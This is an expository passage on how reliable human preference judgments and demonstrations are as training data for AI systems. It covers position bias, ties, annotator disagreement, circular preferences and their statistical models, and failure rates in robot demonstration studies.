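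Shuffling the order of two replies can balance out position effects only if it happens before people see them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that humans preferred the second reply almost exactly half the time. But the human choices came from existing datasets, and the researchers assigned the replies to positions afterwards, which would hide any position effect in the original choices without removing it. The AI judges did see the shuffled order, and they chose the second reply 52%, 53% and 61% of the time.

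Pairs of identical outputs test for position effects more cleanly, because only position differs. If people must choose one, any consistent preference for the first or second is a position effect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used identical replies as an attention check in a similarity-rating task, and annotators gave the top score in 31 of 32 cases.

### Why near-ties are unstable

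In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of repeating a choice depends on how far apart the two outputs are in value. For a person with $\beta = 1$:

| Gap in value | Picks the better output | Makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Position also matters most in near-ties, because a person with no clear preference has little else to base a choice on. Xu and colleagues noticed that some workers clicked one side mainly when the items were hard to tell apart. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second reply led by 5.1 points, and 3.7 of those points came from pairs in which annotators found one reply only slightly better. AI judges are also more affected by position when the items are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the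 pairs of school texts that differed most in difficulty, but on only 66% of the closest pairs.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing one answer changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the difference between the two items' scores. A flipped answer therefore hardly affects the ranking when two summaries are nearly equal, but affects it a lot when one is good and the other is terrible. A developer who treats all flips alike may reject an annotator who is inconsistent only on close pairs. The argument is weaker when all the outputs are close, such as when a developer compares two versions of the same model, because the near-ties then decide the result.

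### Forced choices and ties

When annotators have no preference between two items but must pick one, their random choice is recorded as a preference. Wang and colleagues still left out the tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences instead of avoiding a decision. This can work when there is a difference to find, but real slight preferences and random choices then get the same label. Repeating some of the pairs would show how common the random choices are.

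People asked to explain a choice may not give their real reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose one of two faces and researchers secretly swapped it for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they had never made. The paper adapts this test to feedback for AI systems. Annotators may therefore form their explanations after choosing, and those explanations may be poor evidence of how firm the choice was.

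When people can declare a tie, much of their disagreement is about when to call one. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained in-house annotators and a group from the general public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) has a similar result. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers left out the one who agreed least with the rest. In 63% of disagreements between two of the remaining five, one person had called a tie. When both picked a side, their agreement was fairly good, with an average kappa of 0.68. That average leaves out the pairs people were least sure about, so agreement would probably have been lower if they had been forced to pick a side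 on all 120.

People also differ widely in how much evidence they need before they choose one item over another. Among the painting experts in Zhao and colleagues' study, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. An expert who never declares a tie may notice smaller differences, or may just be willing to guess.

A tie can also mean that both outputs are bad. Watts and colleagues' annotators had a single button for both "equally good" and "equally bad". When they judged that both replies contained invented information, they still chose one as better in 53% of cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has a "neither is valid" option, which at least separates pairs of bad replies from near-ties between good ones.

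### Models that allow for ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so statisticians have extended it. Rao and Kupper proposed a model in 1967 in which people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. The probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}, \qquad \theta \ge 1.$$

The probability that B wins has the same form with $r_A$ and $r_B$ exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The threshold is $\ln\theta$. When $\theta = 1$, the threshold is zero, ties disappear, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$.

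Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats a tie as a third option whose appeal depends on the average value of the two outputs:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B) + \nu \exp((r_A + r_B)/2)}.$$

The number $\nu$ determines how readily people declare ties. With $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 2$, equal outputs tie half the time in both models, but the models differ as the gap grows:

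| Gap in value | Rao and Kupper: A wins | Rao and Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 67% | 30% |

The choice of model matters to a developer who throws ties away. In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the remaining answers still give the right gap, with less precision. In Rao and Kupper's model, people name a winner mostly when the difference seems large, so the developer would estimate a gap of 1 as 1.47. Both models use one number for how readily everybody declares ties, which doesn't suit the experts in Zhao and colleagues' study, whose tie rates differ widely. Estimating a separate number for each person would solve this, if each person judges enough pairs.

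### Indifference and real disagreement

Annotators can split evenly on a pair of replies because nobody has a preference, or because half firmly prefer one reply and half the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such splits in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators who compared the replies directly and could declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, for which the researchers derived preferences from the scores three to five annotators gave each reply.

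A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless all of them had declared a tie or only a slight preference. Although this filter removes many near-ties, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

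Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request that allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
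| How technical the reply is | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table supports this only in part. In one example, two replies about choosing a necklace have 356 and 53 words. People could disagree about which length is better, but the example doesn't show that length decided anyone's choice. Three of the researchers sorted the same samples independently and agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). This shows that they saw similar differences in the replies, but they could still have been wrong about why the annotators disagreed.

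Random mistakes could also produce this much divergence. Suppose four annotators have identical preferences and each independently picks the wrong reply 12% of the time. At least one will disagree with the others on $1 - 0.88^4 - 0.12^4$, or 40%, of pairs. That is close to the 39% in MultiPref, though the comparison is rough because it ignores ties and the filter for slight preferences. Pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite replies are better evidence of real disagreement, since people should rarely call a reply much better by accident.

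Asking each person the same questions twice would help separate slips from differences in taste. Suppose that people repeat their own choices on 80% of pairs, and that two different people agree on 65%. If they truly prefer the same reply on a share $q$ of pairs, they agree on 80% of those. On the rest, they agree only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 20% of the time. So $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.65$, and $q$ is 0.75. Their tastes therefore differ on 25% of pairs, although their answers differ on 35%. This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues had several people's answers to each pair but no repeats from the same person, so they couldn't make this correction.

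A reward model can easily fail to reflect disagreement between annotators, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, and still differed by 1.22 points on pairs where they diverged.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Researchers report widely varying agreement rates for chatbot replies. In another recent study, *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of Chinese replies, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. The table below includes Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

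| Data | Published | Pairs | Tie option | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | 2024 | 21,690 | yes | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 2024 | 209 | yes | 70% |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, before filtering | 2024 | over 7,000 | no | weighted kappa 0.49 |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | about 10,000 | yes | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 scores, in Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | about 12,000 | equal scores | weighted kappa 0.39 |
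| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | 300 | yes | 77–80% |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | 2026 | 120 | yes | alpha 0.47 |

The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected from earlier projects. With a tie option, chance agreement can be as low as 33%, though it stays near 50% if people rarely choose a tie.

The rates also depend on the pairs. Jin and colleagues collected replies from 65 models, from very small to very large, and then automatically selected replies that differed. Many of their pairs should therefore have had a clear winner. The same three students would probably have agreed less about two drafts from one model. The students were also all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, and a more varied group might have had more varied tastes. A dataset may have 80% agreement because the annotators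 were careful, the pairs were easy or the annotators were like-minded, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

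## Tests for circular preferences

Researchers can test an annotator's consistency by repeating a pair to see whether she gives the same answer, or by checking whether her choices among three outputs contradict each other. If she prefers summary A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. Preferences with this property are transitive. If she picks C over A instead, her choices form a cycle and are intransitive.

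### Why one score per output cannot represent a cycle

A cycle doesn't have to come from carelessness. Suppose an annotator judges these three summaries of the bridge report:

| | Factual errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2 | 100 |
| Summary B | 1 | 200 |
| Summary C | 0 | 300 |

Suppose a rater compares three summaries. A is the shortest and C the longest, but A has one more error than B, and B has one more than C. The rater cares most about accuracy, but she ignores a difference of one error because she may have miscounted, and picks the shorter summary instead. She therefore picks A over B and B over C. But A has two more errors than C, so she picks C over A. She has no favourite among the three, even though she followed the same sensible rule each time.

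Most reward models give each output a single score. Such a model can't match her choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. If she makes each of her three choices 80% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

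### How many cycles mistakes produce

Now suppose that she does have a true order (A, then B, then C), and that she gets each of the three pairs wrong independently with probability $e$. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A if she is wrong only about the last pair, which has probability $e(1-e)^2$. She goes round the other way if she is wrong about the first two pairs and right about the last, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. Together these give

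$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

| Error rate per pair | Triples with at least one mistake | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 9% |
| 20% | 49% | 16% |
| 30% | 66% | 21% |
| 50% (random choice) | 88% | 25% |

A raw count of cycles doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular, and it also misses most mistakes. If someone whose true order is A, B, C makes a mistake only when comparing A and B, her answers give the order B, A, C, which looks consistent.

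The formula is a rough guide, because A and C differ more than the other pairs and should be easier to tell apart. In the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ and gaps of one point between neighbours, the average error rate is 22%. Cycles appear in 13% of triples, whereas the formula would give 17% at that error rate.

Some biases produce no cycles at all. An annotator who always picks the longer summary has a perfectly transitive order, from longest to shortest.

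*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes counting transitive triples as a cheaper way to measure an annotator's consistency than asking the same questions again. Random answers are transitive 75% of the time if annotators must pick a winner, and 48% of the time if they can declare ties. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices because 75% is so high. But if errors are independent and have the same probability $e$ on every pair, correcting for chance gives the same value, $1 - 4e(1-e)$, for transitivity and for test-retest agreement. At an error rate of 20%, though, a developer needs about two and a half times as many triples as repeated pairs for an equally precise estimate. Amidei also warns that when the criterion is vague, such as overall quality, a cycle may only mean that the annotator judged different pairs by different qualities.

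### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith introduced a measure of consistency for larger sets of items, based on the number of circular triads (triples that form a cycle). Suppose a person judges every pair among $n$ items once. In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others, while in a circular triad each item wins once. An item with $w$ wins beats both of the others in $w(w-1)/2$ triples. Subtracting all of these from the total leaves the number of circular triads:

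$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

If five summaries win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons, the number of circular triads, $d$, is 10 − 7 = 3. Five items can form at most five circular triads, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, where 1 means no circular triads and 0 means the maximum. Deciding each comparison among five items by coin toss would give a higher coefficient on average, 0.5.

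The number of circular triads also depends heavily on which pair a person gets wrong, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) illustrate in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Someone who always prefers the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except for picking 0 over 2, creates one circular triad. If their only exception is picking 0 over 101, they create 100.

### Tversky's gambles

A stronger test asks for each choice many times, so that an occasional slip doesn't decide the result. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used a standard called weak stochastic transitivity. If $P(x,y)$ is the probability that a person picks $x$ over $y$, then

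$$P(x,y) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(y,z) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ together imply } P(x,z) \ge \tfrac12.$$

Tversky designed five gambles to make people break this rule. Gamble a offered $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each later gamble offered 25 cents less with a probability 1/24 higher, up to gamble e with $4.00 and 11/24. Each gamble's card gave the payoff in figures but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc. The difference in probability was hard to see between neighbouring gambles but obvious between a and e, so Tversky expected some people to choose the larger payoff when comparing neighbours but the better odds when comparing a with e.

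Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed this pattern went on to the main experiment. They judged every pair 20 times over five weeks, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly according to Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

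In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected those who seemed likely to produce cycles, this time 15 of 36 students. About 31% of their triples were intransitive. The expected rate was 20% if their choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 30% if they followed a threshold rule like the annotator's above. When one student was shown his own cycles, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky described the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. Whether his cycles were errors depends on whether he would rather give up the rule or the choices.

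These experiments show that cycles can occur, but not how common they are, because Tversky selected both the people and the options. Among 36 new students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did with gambles whose probabilities differed more.

Tversky also explains that people's preferences must be transitive if they evaluate each option separately and then compare the totals. If they instead compare the options one attribute at a time, their preferences can be circular even when they use all the information, for instance because a large difference counts for more than several small ones combined. He argues that people are more likely to evaluate options separately when they see them one at a time. Side-by-side comparisons of AI outputs might therefore encourage circular preferences that separate ratings would not.

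### Cycles from people with consistent orders

Cycles can also appear when nobody has circular preferences and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people rank the summaries of the bridge report:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A | B | C |
| Councillor | B | C | A |
| Local resident | C | A | B |

The engineer and the resident prefer A to B, the engineer and the councillor prefer B to C, and the councillor and the resident prefer C to A. Each summary therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would give all three summaries the same score, although each person has a clear favourite.

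If three people each rank three summaries at random, their majority choices form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, under assumptions it describes as mild, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of replies increases. One cycle among thousands of replies is enough to count, so this result doesn't mean that most triples are circular.

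Regenwetter and colleagues point out that one person can behave like these three people. In their example, a professor meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to where she taught that day. Her order of the places is transitive every day but changes from day to day. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though her preferences are never circular.

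There is a limit to what changing orders can explain. Any one order can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the probabilities of the three choices can't add up to more than 2:

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) \le 2.$$

The professor is exactly at this limit. Someone who makes each choice 80% of the time has a total of 2.4, which exceeds the limit, so changing orders alone can't explain those choices.

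Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data by this standard. Only one of the eight students violated it significantly, and another was borderline. The student quoted above had a total of 2.15 for gambles a, c and e, but with only 20 answers per pair, such a small excess could easily be chance. In an earlier reanalysis, Iverson and Falmagne found a flaw in Tversky's statistical test. With the correct test, only one student significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

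The researchers then ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not select for signs of intransitivity. Each student judged every pair 20 times in each of three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 fitted the model of changing orders perfectly and only two violated it significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce up to about three such violations. Counting circular triads would have been misleading, because the two sets with significant violations had 29 and 46 circular triads out of a possible 100, while one set without a significant violation had 55, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin tosses.

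These results are compatible with transitive preferences but don't prove that people have them. Answering by coin toss would also satisfy the limit, and 20 answers per pair may be too few to detect a small violation. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations chosen at random, so it would probably detect a smaller share of the small ones.

### Later replications and response times

In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Tversky's gamble experiment and six replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. They fitted a model in which people weigh the difference in payoff against the difference in probability, and their preference can switch as the gambles get further apart. For about a third of participants, this model fitted best and predicted the cycles that occurred. A transitive model also fitted well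 for a third of those participants, so the evidence of circular preferences is clear for roughly one participant in five.

The disagreement is partly about which standard to use. Ranyard and colleagues use weak stochastic transitivity, which Regenwetter and colleagues reject because a person whose preference order changes can violate it even if each order is transitive. Ranyard and colleagues also found that 8 of the 18 students in the 2011 experiment chose as if they looked only at the payoff or only at the probability. People who choose this way are very consistent but ignore half of the information.

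*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate circular preferences from mistakes. People are slower and make more mistakes when a choice is close, so a cycle caused by a mistake should usually include at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets on gambles, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices.

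Their full method is stricter and counts $x$ as truly preferred to $y$ only if, for any time limit, the person picked $x$ within that limit at least as often as $y$. One participant made the three choices in a cycle 55%, 80% and 60% of the time, and another 65%, 90% and 60%. Only the second person's cycle passed the test. The second person's rates also add up to 2.15, which exceeds the limit for changing orders, while the first person's add up to 1.95, which does not. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of violations reflect circular preferences. Their conclusion depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger, which many experiments support.

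### Judgments of language model outputs

No published study appears to measure how often one person's choices among language model outputs form a cycle. Many preference datasets can't be used for this because they contain only two replies per prompt or different people judged different pairs. Researchers would need to collect at least three replies to the same prompt and have each person judge every pair, preferably more than once.

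Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that human preferences sometimes conflict, but the reward models they trained on 26 million pairs give each reply a single score. Their largest model beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. A benchmark that names one best reply for each prompt contains no cycles for the model to get wrong, so this result doesn't show that cycles are rare.

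Evidence from other fields doesn't show how often people's preferences are circular. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports widespread intransitivity in datasets on elections, online games and other contests, but pooled votes and match results don't show any one person's preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) mentions circular choices as a problem with AI judges, but their rates can't be used as estimates for people.

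A future study will need to allow for ordinary mistakes. The repeated choices about personalised assistants suggested an error rate of at least 20% under simple assumptions. That rate would produce cycles in about 16% of triples, so finding cycles in 15% of triples would not be evidence of circular preferences. Finding that most cycles run in the same direction would not be evidence either, because if a person has a true order and a 10% error rate on every pair, one direction is nine times as common as the other.

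### Rankings hide cycles

An annotator who ranks a full set of summaries can't record a cycle, even if her preferences are circular. Ranking three summaries at random always produces a consistent order, whereas choosing at random within each of the three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The absence of cycles in ranking data is therefore not evidence of careful judgment. Separate ratings can't record a cycle either, because numbers always have an order, apart from ties.

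The uncertainty behind the cycle remains. The annotator who weighs factual errors against length could rank her three summaries A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. Each ranking agrees with two of her pairwise choices and contradicts the third. If she gave a different ranking on each of three days, her answers would look the same as those of the engineer, the councillor and the resident. A developer who collected only one ranking would have no sign that she might have given another.

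A single mistake in a ranking can affect several comparisons. If a rater accidentally puts the best of four summaries last, three of the six comparisons in the ranking are wrong, but the six don't contradict each other.

Amidei suggests software that skips any pair whose answer follows from earlier ones. After an annotator picks A over B and B over C, the program records A over C without asking. This saves work and guarantees transitive data, but it can add errors. If C is really the best of the three and the annotator was wrong only about B and C, the program also records the wrong answer for A and C. Asking about a sample of the skipped pairs would show how often this happens.

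### Models that allow cycles

Statisticians have developed models that can represent cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024, revised 2026) splits preferences into a part that ordinary scores can explain and a cyclic part. Its main method uses the strength of each preference as well as which option won.

Suppose people on average prefer A to B by 2 points, B to C by 2 points, and A to C by 1 point. If these strengths were differences between the options' scores, they would sum to zero going from A to B to C and back to A. Here they sum to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the cyclic part is 1 point per pair. Removing it leaves A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2, which matches scores of 2, 1 and 0. The original preferences are still transitive despite their cyclic part, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. With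 these scores, people would prefer C to A, completing a cycle, only if the cyclic part were larger than 2 points.

The extra flexibility requires a lot of data. For ten outputs, ordinary scores involve nine independent numbers, and the cyclic part can add up to 36 more. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the smallest set of circular triads that explains the data. Their model assumes fixed preferences, so a developer who applied it to pooled or changing preferences could mistake a Condorcet cycle for a circular preference.

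Duan and colleagues instead describe each item by several numbers, so that A can be strong against B but weak against C. In their small illustration with five players, a model that allows cycles correctly predicts 66.7% of games, compared with 64.6% for one that doesn't. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this difference. An apparent cycle may also rest on very little data. In this illustration, the two results that contradict the overall order come from just three games each.

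For language models, the amount of computation is another obstacle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that some earlier models could represent circular preferences but had to compare replies in pairs, so the computation grew with the square of the number of replies. An ordinary reward model can rank 64 replies with 64 scores, but a model that compares every pair has 2,016 comparisons to make.

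Even if a model represents a cycle correctly, there is no best reply to train towards. Suppose reply A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal margins. A policy that always gives the same reply loses to one of the others, and only a policy that gives each reply a third of the time doesn't lose on average to any alternative.

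## Teaching experiments: demonstrations against comparisons

In theory, a developer learns more from a demonstration than from a comparison if people are reliable, and less if they make many mistakes. To find out how reliable they are in each format, researchers need people to pursue the same goal in both, preferably one the researchers know. Few experiments meet this condition. In many more, researchers count how often people fail when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

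### A known goal on a grid

Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, on the kind of grid they had used in their simulations. Each person saw how many points each of the four tile colours was worth. To demonstrate, they steered a dot with the arrow keys and tried to score as many points as possible in 25 steps, with 250 extra points for reaching the bottom-right corner. To compare, they picked the better of two finished paths. Everyone gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of point values.

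People's comparisons were close to optimal, but their demonstrations were not. The paper gives no error rates, but the difference shows in how well an algorithm learned the points from each format. With demonstrations, the algorithm learned better when the researchers fitted β to the person's other answers than when they set it to 1 (p = 0.02). With comparisons, fitting made no clear difference (p = 0.34). These results fit the idea that people compared reliably but demonstrated more erratically than a β of 1 implies.

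The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The dot moved six times a second, so a full demonstration lasted about four seconds. If a person didn't press a key in time for a step, the dot kept moving in its last direction. In the comparisons, people had as long as they liked and could see how many steps each path had on each colour. Suppose a red tile earns 3 points and a blue one loses 1. A path with six red tiles and four blue ones then scores 14, and a path with four red and six blue scores 6, so anyone who does the sum correctly will choose the first path.

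The study therefore shows that a difficult interface produces errors, not that people are worse at demonstrating in general. It also doesn't separate accidental key presses from poor planning. Four arrow keys and 25 steps allow about $10^{15}$ sequences of moves, so even someone with perfect control might miss the best one. The order of the tasks could matter too, because everyone gave all their demonstrations first and knew the grid well by the time they made comparisons. A fairer test would let people draw a path slowly and correct it, and would hide the tile counts during comparisons.

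### Written answers under time pressure

Chatbot developers usually collect written demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, recruited online workers to answer 1,000 instructions, asking them to spend one to two minutes on each answer and not to look anything up. They then trained two copies of a language model, each on a different half of the answers, and had each copy answer the instructions from the other half. In other tasks, they asked workers to compare a human answer with the model's and to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each pair.

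In over 20% of pairs, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human's. One instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest". The human described a forest in nature that isn't on any map, while the model described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker who compared them chose the model's answer.

The example suggests why comparing can be easier than writing. The writer had to know the term, while the person comparing only had to recognise the better definition. But people can also fail to recognise a wrong definition, and the person comparing might also have preferred a fluent but incorrect technical definition to the one about a natural forest.

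The 20% is not an error rate for demonstrations, because a human answer can lose to a better one without containing a mistake, or win and still be wrong. Some of the workers' comparisons were presumably mistaken too. The screening may also have favoured the model. To take part, workers had to pass three test comparisons, one of which accepted only the longer of two correct answers to a geometry question, so people who preferred the short answer failed. If the model tended to give more detail than the human writers, as it did about random forests, the remaining workers may have been too inclined to choose its answers.

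Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing these answers remained fairly easy under time pressure. They inferred this from the results of training models on the data with two methods, and didn't check the comparisons against known answers. Iterative label refinement puts the model's answer into the training data where workers confidently preferred it, then retrains the model from the start. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model towards the answers people chose and away from those they rejected. The results looked most like those of simulated runs that combined poor demonstrations with perfect comparisons.

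This evidence is indirect because the resemblance could have other causes. The simulated runs used maths problems and a model a tenth of the size. For the runs on human data, the researchers kept only comparisons in which workers were at least moderately confident, which probably removed many mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers. If it shared a bias with the workers, such as favouring longer answers, the training would appear to succeed even though the comparisons were poor. Experts could estimate the workers' error rate more directly by rechecking a few hundred pairs.

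### How often robot demonstrations fail

Failures are easier to count in robotics, because anyone can see whether the robot has completed its task. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. Each person had to produce ten successful demonstrations from starting positions that a learning algorithm chose. For half of the people, the cube started near the goal and gradually moved further away between demonstrations. The median person in this group failed five times. For the other half, the algorithm chose positions where it was most uncertain, and the median person failed eleven times.

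In Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues' *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), people controlled a simulated robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a sensor, and had about 19 seconds to put a mug in a box. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares three ways of recording a demonstration and reports how often the robot succeeded when it replayed the recording.

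| Task | Demonstrators and interface | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube (Hou and colleagues) | Joystick, starting near the goal | 33% |
| | Joystick, starting where the algorithm was uncertain | 52% |
| Mug in a box (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Novices, ordinary view of the robot hand | 47% |
| | Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 27% |
| | Experts, ordinary view | 10% |
| Picking up a peg (*How Should We Teach Robots?*) | Joystick | 1% |
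| | Hand gestures | 7% |
| | Guiding the arm by hand | 12% |
| Placing a probe (*How Should We Teach Robots?*) | Guiding the arm by hand | 17% |

(The percentages for the cube come from the medians, so that five failures and ten successes count as 33%. A failed replay may be the robot's fault and not the demonstrator's.)

We can infer little about demonstrations in general from these failure rates, because they range from 1% to 52% depending on the task, the interface and the person. Experience made a large difference with the mug. Highlighting the thumb and index finger may have helped novices too, but six people used each display and their results varied widely, so the 20-point gap between displays is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The novice figures are slightly too favourable, because everyone had to succeed 20 times in practice before the test and the researchers withdrew one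 novice who couldn't do this within 45 minutes.

No interface is best for every task. In *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), people succeeded more often and needed fewer attempts with a virtual-reality controller than with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device for controlling movement in three dimensions. Twelve students in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) needed less practice guiding the robot's arm by hand than controlling it remotely. Robots trained on the hand-guided demonstrations did best at opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but worse at pressing a sanitiser dispenser, which takes force.

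People may also feel surer of a demonstration than of a comparison. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, asked 72 people to teach a computer to land a simulated spacecraft and another 72 to teach it to caption pictures. In both tasks, people were more confident in their demonstrations than in their comparisons. The researchers didn't report how often the demonstrations or comparisons were right, so the extra confidence may be unwarranted.

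A 47% failure rate for demonstrations isn't as bad as a 47% error rate for comparisons, which is close to guessing. Developers can also see and discard failed demonstrations, whereas a mistaken comparison looks exactly like a correct one. At a 47% failure rate, they need about 1.9 attempts for each successful demonstration, so the failures take extra time but needn't affect what the robot learns.

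Successful demonstrations can still be poor. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten people taught a robot arm to pick up an object without stopping. Most took more than five seconds, and the researchers conclude that non-experts can't give fast demonstrations or aren't comfortable doing so. A robot that only imitates these demonstrations will also be slow.

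A demonstration may also be reasonable given what the person saw but hard for a robot to learn from. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained robots on the successful demonstrations from each display. When the robot learned from a depth camera's view, demonstrations with the thumb and index finger highlighted gave the lowest success rate of the three novice groups, 46%. When the robot instead received the positions of the mug and of points on its own fingers, the same demonstrations gave the highest success rate, 57%. People may have responded to details that were hard to make out in the camera's view, which would have made their movements look less consistent than they were.

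### Slips, bad plans and habits

A demonstration can differ from what a person wants because they fail to carry out their plan, because the plan is bad, or because they show what they usually do rather than what they would like a machine to do.

Execution errors include dropping the mug or missing a keypress. The person usually notices, so a developer can ask whether the attempt went as intended and offer another try. Choosing between two recordings mostly avoids these errors, since a click takes little skill. Execution errors can still have a consistent direction, as they did in the slow demonstrations of picking up an object.

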